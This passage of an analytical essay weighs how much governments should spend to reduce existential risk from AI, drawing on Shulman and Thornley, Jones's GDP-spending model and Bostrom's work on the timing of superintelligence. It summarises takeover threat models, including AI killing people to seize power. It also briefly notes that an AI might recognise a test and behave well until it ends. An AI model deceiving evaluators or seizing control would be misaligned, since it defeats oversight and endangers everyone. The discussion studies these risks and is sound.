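| Cautious, but valuing each healthy year at $100,000 instead of each life at $7 million | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| 0.5 points of risk, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The third version uses about 14.6 billion American life-years, or 44 per person, which suggests that 40 was a reasonable round number for the earlier calculations. The package as a whole only just passes in this version. It would fail at $50,000 per life-year, a figure American health researchers often cite, though Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass.

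The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. To make it plausible, they ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Their best guess is five in a thousand. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and the cautious version of the argument would fail if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. The method is applied close to its usual range, since a cut of 0.055 points over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 a year, and studies of risky jobs often use 1 in 10,000.

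The package allows up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance, compared with roughly $300 billion for protection from disease. Counting only Americans alive today and keeping the other cautious assumptions, the AI part would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. This low threshold is a better guide to AI safety work than the result for the whole package. A comment on the EA Forum version of the chapter made the general point that even if a package passes as a whole, a government should fund each part only if that part is worth its own cost.

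Short timelines raise the estimated benefit in two ways. First, at the same discount rate, the benefit would be worth about $1 trillion if the reduction in risk came after 3 years, compared with $646 billion after 10. Second, the estimate of 1.85% per decade is based on spreading the risk from AI evenly over a century. Shulman and Thornley mention that the critical period for AI might be more than a decade away, which would make this decade safer than average. But someone who expects superintelligence by 2031 should place much of the century's AI risk in the next few years, which would give a programme more risk to reduce.

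### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

The cost-benefit test also limits what a government may ask of its citizens. Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument has no workable limit of this kind. In the 100,000-year example, removing 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk saves more future lives than there are people now alive, so the argument would justify almost any hardship. A government that followed it might raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It might also hold back technologies that would improve or lengthen the lives of people alive now. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies can't base policy on the argument.

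Ord, a longtermist himself, disagreed on the EA Forum. People who believe that everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, don't usually conclude that the rich must give up nearly everything for the poor. Similarly, someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the living. Some reasons to care about extinction, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations, don't depend on the number of future lives. Longtermists can also take account of what voters will accept. Ord proposed raising spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, until the world spends more on it than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

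Shulman and Thornley replied that they meant only the argument that adds up future lives and treats their loss as overwhelming. They accepted that other longtermist arguments don't demand too much. But they objected that a finance ministry can't use those arguments, as it can use cost-benefit analysis, to work out how much risk a programme must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. This seems right about budgets, but it doesn't refute Ord's moral point, since a longtermist can hold moderate views without contradiction.

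They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and later ones achieve less because earlier ones have already lowered the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped disease ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network has already halved the chance that an escaped disease ends civilisation, the same laboratories cut the total by only a quarter of a point. This reasoning is sound for money spent on similar defences. It is less convincing for AI if the most effective measure is a long and costly delay, which a longtermist would accept far more readily than someone who hopes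 that AI will cure their illness.

Longtermism has a smaller role in their proposal. Some projects, such as refuges where a few thousand people could survive a disaster and rebuild, do little for people alive today but might save humanity's future. Governments can count what citizens would pay for these projects out of concern for others, as the Justice Department did when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists would try to persuade citizens to pay more, but would promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

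### Everyone dying at once

Both the life-year sum and the cost-benefit test treat extinction as a very large number of separate deaths, so a disaster that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone. For a longtermist, the survivors matter enormously because their descendants might recover. Several readers of Alexander's essay thought the two views lead to different choices here, since refuges would save few of the people alive today. One of them added that the difference matters less for AI than for disease. Nanda notes how hard it would be to kill everyone, including Australian farmers and submarine crews, but says the distinction matters little to him because the collapse of civilisation would be terrible enough.

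Most people seem to see more in extinction than the number of deaths, or at least can be led to. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. So Herd is probably right that few people start from the distant future, but many will care about it when someone brings it up. The life-year sum leaves out this concern, and it also leaves out many living people's wish for their children and their life's work to outlast them.

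The comparison can also go against safety work. A 1% chance of saving all 8.2 billion people saves the same number of lives on average as saving 82 million for certain, but a donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone will prefer the certain option. Governments can usually ignore this preference because they fund hundreds of safety measures, and the successes and failures average out. Human extinction is a single event, so the results can't average out in the same way, and a programme to prevent it will probably make no difference. Nanda accepts that people may reasonably differ about such bets, but notes that we already expect bridges and aeroplanes to have far less than a 0.1% chance of disaster.

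### If people survive a takeover

An AI takeover might leave many people alive, which would reduce the loss to the present generation. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time and, on average, kill about half of the people now alive. He thinks AI systems might kill people to seize or keep power, or as a side effect of building factories and power plants that make the Earth uninhabitable. But sparing people would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually use, so AI systems might spare people even if they cared only slightly about keeping them alive.

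Greenblatt calls these notes speculative, and others give quite different numbers. One reader put the chance that AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back if factories destroy their surroundings. He expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction, and his probabilities imply that about 89% of people would die on average.

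If a takeover would kill half of all people, removing a percentage point of takeover risk adds 0.2 years to the average life instead of 0.4. If it would kill 89%, the gain is 0.36 years. These figures leave out the harm to survivors, who would have lost all control over their lives and might live in conditions as bad as death.

Using Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll, cutting the risk of a takeover 3 years from now by one percentage point adds about ten weeks to the expected life of someone alive today. The same reduction for a takeover 30 years from now adds about five weeks. Everyone on Earth would gain this time, and the economist Charles Jones has modelled how much a society should be willing to pay for such a gain.

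## How much to spend if only living people count

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) concludes that the United States could usually justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk, even if it gave no weight to future generations. The paper starts from a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on work and spending in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

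He puts little weight on the pandemic. It was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people. The Covid figure is therefore better evidence that a rich country will make large sacrifices to save lives than evidence of how large those sacrifices should be.

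His second argument starts from the usual American figure of $10 million per life, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Removing the risk can be worth more than a year's income because death would take all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the country could spread the cost over that time, spending 5–10% of income each year.

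The $100,000 is a ceiling because it is the value of removing the whole risk. Nobody knows how to do that, and a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth only $10,000 a person. Jones built a model that accounts for how well the spending works.

### Consumption now or a better chance of living

The model has one typical American, who stands for the whole country. This person has an income *y* and spends part of it, *x*, on lowering the risk. The rest, *c* = *y* − *x*, goes on consumption. After *T* years the danger comes, once. With probability δ(*x*) everyone dies, and otherwise people live out the rest of their lives, which are worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

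*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption before the danger comes, and β discounts later benefits at about 1% a year. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition so that the share of income spent on safety, *s*, depends on a product of three numbers:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

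Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. Jones thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01%, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. With a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

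Effectiveness should fall as spending grows, because the easiest improvements come first. The full model therefore uses a curve for the risk:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1%. The fraction that money can remove is φ, which he sets at one half, so even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%. The last number, α, determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

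The best level of spending then solves this equation:

*e*^(α*x*) = αφδ₀ × β*V*/*u*′(*c*)

The term *u*′(*c*) is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. It rises as people give up more, so for someone who has already given up 16% of their consumption, losing the next dollar hurts about 40% more than losing the first. This keeps the model's recommended spending on safety from rising to nearly everything people have.

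### What the model recommends

If the danger is ten years away, a 40-year-old American who expects to live to 80 would have 30 years left when it comes, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives his results with one assumption changed at a time.

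| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
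| Future people count too, equal in number to the present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget as well as raise it. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the country would need less money to remove most of that risk.

In the last row, a little concern for the future nearly doubles the budget. Jones includes only as many future people as are alive now, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because they would live it from birth. Including them triples the value of avoiding extinction. A longtermist would include vastly more people, but the budget could not grow in proportion, because spending has diminishing effects and people still need money to live on.

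No one knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The average optimal budget was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was optimal in about 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was optimal in about 33%. With the modest allowance for future people, the average rose to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which spending nothing was optimal fell to 15%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probability that a given budget is right.

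The zeros come from cases where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending five times less effective reduces the best budget to zero. Assumptions that reasonable people might hold can therefore support either a huge programme or none.

### Counting the cost of every year

The baseline result fails a simple check in dollars. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 comes to about $8,800 a person each year, or $88,000 over ten years. This lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $25,000 at $7.5 million a life. A person would therefore do better to spend nothing.

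The equation seems to mix units. Its effectiveness term counts the results of ten years of payments, but it compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, so people in effect pay for one year and get ten years' worth of safety. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, also writes the baseline payment as 16% of $86,000, one year's income per person. The baseline fails whether people pay for one year or ten. With only one year of payments, the risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points, a benefit worth about $3,900 at a cost of $8,800.

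Later presentations of the work keep the same numbers. In slides from August 2025, Jones uses the same assumptions and reports the same simulation results. Jones also states that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. This shows the problem, because each person would give up $56,000 of consumption for a reduction worth about $19,000. The abstract of Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), writing in January for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, still gave the average as slightly more than 8%.

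Counting the cost of every year means dividing the right-hand side of the equation by *T*. With a 1% risk and the other baseline assumptions, the first dollar spent then buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero however near or distant the danger is. By a rough estimate, the best budget would also be zero in about 85% of the random runs, compared with a third in Jones's version.

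Even with the correction, large spending is still reasonable at higher levels of risk. If the risk is 5% and ten years away, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. That costs each person about $46,000 in total and buys a reduction in risk worth about $82,000. The best budget rises above zero once the risk passes about 2.4% with ten years to go, or 1.7% with two. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, these thresholds double.

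Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of those thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 1% for 2030 with rapid progress, and the median in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%. A government that used the corrected model would spend nothing at 1% and a large part of national income at 10%.

Future generations make more difference after the correction than before it. At 1% risk and ten years, Jones's modest allowance for them raises the justified spending from zero to 2.7% of GDP a year. Counting only people alive today was enough to justify a vast programme in his own version, but at this level of risk the corrected version justifies no spending without some concern for future generations, unless the first dollars are more effective than his curve assumes.

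### How the date changes the budget

When a danger is nearer, people stand to lose more years of life, but there are fewer years in which to spend. In Jones's results, these effects nearly cancel when the danger is 5 to 10 years away. The best budget is 16.9% of GDP a year at 5 years and 15.8% at 10. At 20 years it falls to 10.2%, because spending over more years can make up for spending less in each. Jones gives no result for a danger less than five years away, but his equation can be solved for a danger two years away.

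| Years until the danger | Jones's equation, 1% risk | Every year's cost counted, 1% risk | Every year's cost counted, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 0% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 0% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 0% | 1.5% |

In the second column, a date only two years away cuts the budget sharply, and with less than about 20 months left it would be zero. The drop comes mostly from the mismatch of units. A ten-year programme gets ten years of safety work for the price of one, while a two-year programme gets only two, which makes the shorter one seem a poor bargain. The drop is therefore weak evidence that very short timelines make safety spending pointless.

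With every year's cost included and a 5% risk, the pattern reverses, and the yearly effort should be larger when the danger is nearer. Someone who faces the danger in two years has 38 of their 40 remaining years at stake, compared with 30 if it is ten years away, and has less time to do the work. Over the whole period, the two-year programme costs 57% of one year's GDP and the ten-year programme 83%. The two-year total is smaller because giving up more than a quarter of one's consumption at once hurts more than giving up a little each year.

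This result assumes that a billion dollars does as much good in a two-year rush as in a ten-year programme. If research takes time no matter how much is spent, the best budget for a near date could be far below 28.5%. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the danger will come. A country that gives short timelines only a one in five chance has less reason to cut its consumption so sharply, although money spent now might also help if AI arrives later.

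### What the first $100 billion would have to achieve

Nobody is proposing to spend a sixth of GDP on AI safety, so the more practical question is whether the first few billion dollars are worth spending. Jones's model is least informative there, because he sets how strongly spending reduces risk by guessing what a whole year's GDP would achieve. The resulting curve implies that $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, would lower a 1% risk by only 0.001 percentage points.

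Shulman and Thornley assume that a package costing up to $400 billion would cut the risk of global catastrophe by about a twentieth. On Jones's baseline curve, the same sum would cut the risk from AI by only about one two-hundredth. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the package also covers disease and nuclear war, but the gap is large enough to determine whether a programme is worth its cost.

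The three-number formula is also more favourable to small budgets than the curve is. It assumes that each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by the same percentage, so money does a lot of good when spending is low. Adjusted for every year's cost and the life people have left when the danger comes, the formula recommends spending about 0.12% of GDP a year (about $38 billion) on a 1% risk ten years away, and about 0.8% ($260 billion) if the danger is two years away. The curve recommends spending nothing in either case, although both calculations use the same risk and the same value of life.

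In his October 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion. He acknowledged that the calculation behind this claim leaves out how effective the spending would be. We can instead ask how effective it would need to be to justify that amount.

If the danger is three years away and the country spends $100 billion a year until then, the cost is about $880 for each of 340 million Americans. A person who now has 40 years left would lose 37 of them, worth about $9.25 million. The spending is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.99%. If the danger is ten years away, the same yearly spending costs about $2,900 a person and protects fewer years of life, so it has to lower the risk by about 0.04 points.

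This calculation needs no curve and counts only Americans alive today. It supports Jones's practical conclusion better than his 15.8% does, because a reduction of one part in a hundred seems achievable for a serious programme. It also shows that a near date can strengthen the case for a fixed yearly budget, because there are fewer years to pay for and more life to save if the work can finish in time.

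More spending could also increase the risk, though the model assumes it never does. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an EA Forum post about Jones's paper, pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. The commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year might increase the risk on balance. A programme that started at that size would have to hire quickly, and some of what it paid for might help companies build more capable AI. This is a better argument for expanding in stages than for leaving spending where it is.

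### What people spend now

Jones thinks the right amount is far larger than what is spent today, but there is no agreed figure for current spending. In slides from July 2025, Jones listed both the current amount and the evidence that such spending works as open questions.

The EA Forum post claims in its title that spending falls short by more than three "OOMs" (orders of magnitude), or more than a thousandfold. The post gives Jones's range as 1–8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The upper figure is a mistake, since 8% of the same GDP would be about $2.3 trillion. A thousandfold shortfall from the lower figure would put actual spending below $290 million a year. The title's claim is a rough indication of scale and isn't based on a count of actual budgets.

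If the true figure were $290 million, that would be about 85 cents per American. At $10 million a life, 85 cents would be worth paying to reduce each person's risk of death by about one in 12 million. Even if actual spending were ten times as high, it would be about a hundredth of the lowest budget in the post. So the conclusion that a government should spend more doesn't depend on a precise total, although the size of the increase does.

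Counting AI safety spending properly requires first deciding what qualifies. Grants for research on controlling advanced AI clearly do, as does funding for a public institute that tests models for dangerous abilities. Work inside AI companies is harder to classify, since training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Similarly, Lashkari argues that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so safety spending is hard to separate from decisions about AI itself.

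For scale, Jones notes that the United States spent about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting or preventing climate change, and that AI investment was about 1% of GDP when he discussed the paper in 2025. His $100 billion would therefore have been about a third of US AI investment, and his baseline would have been about sixteen times that investment.

### Whether a country would pay

A government that valued its citizens' lives at $10 million each might still choose not to spend this much. The economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger. But in *Existential AI risk* (2025), she doubts that the value of a statistical life measures what people will actually pay to prevent extinction. She tests this on asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

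The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including a successful mission in 2022 to change an asteroid's path. Chevalier estimates the yearly chance of an impact fatal to all or much of the country at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that would lower each American's risk by about 12 in a million and save about 4,000 lives on average. If the total cost is $3 billion, that is about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline.

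Public opposition doesn't explain the low spending. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, while 60% wanted it to be a top priority. Spending may be low because people don't see extinction as the sum of everyone's deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. The probability of extinction from AI could be even harder for voters to judge, because they can't check it against a record of past events, as they can with asteroid impacts.

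Countries can also leave the work to others. Staying at home or buying vaccines during the pandemic mainly protected the people who did so. Deflecting an asteroid protects people even in countries that paid nothing, and so would safety research that prevented an AI catastrophe. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. A country might even take advantage of another's caution by developing AI faster. According to Gilson, Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which may think that stopping alone would change nothing. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

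At Chevalier's implied value of a life, spending $100 billion a year for three years would have to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, ten times the earlier figure. But her value is based on what governments have paid for asteroid defence, which isn't good evidence of what people's lives are worth to them. If small risks are hard to understand and countries wait for each other to act, governments will spend too little even by their own citizens' standards. Her estimate is therefore better evidence that the money will be hard to raise than that it would be wasted.

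Lashkari doubts other parts of the framework. Some catastrophes would leave people alive but without work, or give a few people lasting control over everyone else. A calculation based on deaths omits these harms and so understates the value of prevention. People might also want extra protection when nobody can state the odds with confidence. Jones averages over possible risks, while a more cautious planner would give more weight to the worst plausible estimate.

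Lashkari also notes that knowledge about the danger will grow as AI develops. A model with one decision at the start can't show the value of starting with a modest programme, learning from it and expanding if the danger proves real. That gradual approach is attractive if there are ten years, but if there are only two, a government might have to commit most of the money before it learned much.

The losses from delay are the hardest to include. Jones lists slowing AI down, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, as possible ways to reduce the risk. His model takes the arrival of AI and the growth that follows as given, so it counts safety spending but not any cures or income people would lose while they waited. In an earlier paper, from 2024, he weighs those benefits against the danger and finds that people might accept a surprisingly large risk of extinction if AI also lowered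 the death rate.

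## The view that people alive today gain from reaching superintelligence sooner

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from old age and disease. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues that any calculation of what is best for people alive today has to include these deaths, because superintelligence might prevent most of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

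Bostrom thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Some writers instead compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a person who refuses to play is safe. The patient may live for several more months without surgery, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation may kill the patient, but it may also give them many years of good health. The best time to operate depends on how long the patient can wait and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

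In this comparison, the benefit of the operation is medicine far more advanced than today's. Bostrom imagines treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, kill every cell of a tumour without side effects, and return old bodies to youthful health. Superintelligence might also help prevent wars and stop engineered diseases.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching gives a longer expected life whenever

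(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which both choices give the same average lifespan. Bostrom has said it would be misleading to call this an acceptable level of risk. Launching with a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately still gives an expected 140 years of life. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when the danger might be smaller.

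The threshold applies to the risk of extinction, and Bostrom thinks people could accept an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence (AI whose aims conflict with ours), because it might not kill everyone. That follows only if survivors of a takeover would also receive the long and healthy lives, and we can't infer that from an estimate of how many people would survive.

### How long to wait

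Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, the rate is *m*₁, or 1/1400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety work lowers this probability at a steady rate *r*. After *t* years, the risk is

*P* = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)

If the risk falls by 20% a year, *r* is 0.223, because *e*^(−0.223) is 0.8. The expected remaining life of someone alive today is then

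(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second term is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider the effect of waiting a little longer, expressed as a rate per year. People gain a year of ordinary life, and the risk falls by *rP*. But a fraction *m*₀ of them die before the launch and lose a chance of 1 − *P* at 1,400 more years. The gains and losses are equal when

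*rP* = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Solving for *P* gives the risk at which people should stop waiting, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The time it takes to reach that level is the best launch time:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth of its current level each year. The number in brackets is then 2.04, so the best wait is about 3.2 years, when the risk is 9.8%. Waiting that long raises the average remaining life from 1,120 years to about 1,169. If the risk starts at 5% and falls at the same rate, the number is 0.51 and the best wait is zero, because a year of work would remove only one percentage point of risk, too little to make up for the deaths in that year.

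The best wait is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is extremely slow and the work is soon done when it is very fast. With a starting risk of 95%, the best wait is 17 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, 15.5 years at 10% and just over one year at 99%. (The paper's table has 14.3 years for the 1% case, but its formula gives 31.)

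### The value of safety and the price of delay

In this model, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to the expected life of everyone alive today, compared with 0.4 years without life extension. The prospect of life extension is a reason for people to want superintelligence sooner, but it also makes reducing the risk 35 times as valuable to them. Someone who expects to live for centuries after a successful launch should be especially willing to fund safety work that doesn't delay it, such as research done alongside development.

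Work that requires a delay has to lower the risk by more to be worthwhile. By the equation above, another year of waiting must lower it by more than *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁, which is about 1.9 percentage points when the risk is 20%. Lowering the risk by one percentage point without a delay is therefore worth about as much to people alive today as launching six months sooner.

But the constant death rate, a simplification also used in the earlier life-year sum, overstates the harm of short delays. It implies about 205 million deaths a year, or 2.5% of people, while the actual number is 62 million, or about 0.76%.

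With the actual death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces risk by about 0.5 percentage points, rather than 1.9. The best delay then rises from about three years to about eight in the 20% case, and from zero to about two in the 5% case. These figures are rough, but the correction matters most for delays of a few years, which Bostrom's models tend to favour.

People alive today have less to gain from hurrying if timelines are already short. If superintelligence is two years away, launching it tomorrow instead could prevent at most two years of deaths. At the actual death rate and a 20% risk from superintelligence, this would benefit them about as much as removing one percentage point of risk. A safety programme that removed two points in those two years would benefit them more than getting superintelligence immediately with the risk still at 20%.

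### Impatience, caution and a better life

Bostrom then changes several assumptions about what people value. One is a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes most of the 1,400 years too distant to count for much. They shrink to the equivalent of 33 years, and the ordinary 40 years shrink to 18. The threshold in the go/no-go calculation falls from 97% to 44%. Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth less than twice as much with life extension as without it, rather than 35 times as much.

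Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year of it were twice as good as a year now, people would have more reason to hurry. Discounting can then favour an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to postpone a much better life. But with 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because people would still want to improve their chance of getting it.

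Many people are also too cautious to judge a gamble by its average outcome. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom accounts for this by making each additional year worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies of how people value length of life. At his middle setting, a person would refuse that coin flip but accept one that multiplied their remaining life by a little over two and a half on heads. Some people would surely refuse that offer too, and ordinary medical choices are a weak guide to how anyone would gamble for 1,400 years.

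*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waits for a risk that falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
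| Each extra year is worth less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The best wait depends more on the starting risk than on any of these preferences. Two people with identical values will disagree by years about how long to wait if one thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 50%. All these waits are calculated with the high death rate of 2.5%, so the best waits for the actual population would be longer.

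### Pausing once the system exists

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on it. Once a system is ready to launch, they can examine it directly, restrict what it can do, and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that.

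Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. Six months of work on the system halves the risk to 10%, and work during the next year would cut the remaining risk by a quarter. By Bostrom's break-even rule, the system should be launched after about 16 months, when the risk is a little under 8%. Waiting another year would still reduce the risk, but by too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. In most of the scenarios he tries, the best pause also lasts months or a few years.

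If progress is fastest once the system exists, it can make sense to hurry to build it and then pause before launching it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system would normally arrive in five years, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. He doubts that anyone can change the arrival date much, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition between companies. A company or government may have more control over how long it pauses before the launch. When timelines are short, most of the remaining choice is also about the length of that pause, because there is little waiting time left to cut.

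A pause also allows testing. Bostrom models a system whose initial risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If we ignore the safety work done between tests, one pass lowers the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch soon after a run of passes and to continue safety work after failures.

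Such a plan does better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge will change their decision when a system fails a test. His model also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail, which may not hold for one that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year, Bostrom's formula gives an immediate launch for someone with eight years left to live on average, and would do so at any risk up to 36%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. They lose almost no expected life by waiting another year, so they should want to wait as long as safety work is making progress, unless they are impatient for a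 better life.

Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many governments and philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to old, sick and poor people shortens the best wait before launch, because they would generally do better with an early one. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

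One might object that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, while a child has not. If years beyond about 70 added little, launching superintelligence early would offer less and mainly put the young at risk, so it would be best to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems unappealing today largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

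That study shows that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't settle how to weigh an old person's chance of living for centuries against a young person's chance of reaching 70. Giving priority to the worst-off could also favour delay if people think that dying at 10 is worse luck than dying at 80.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

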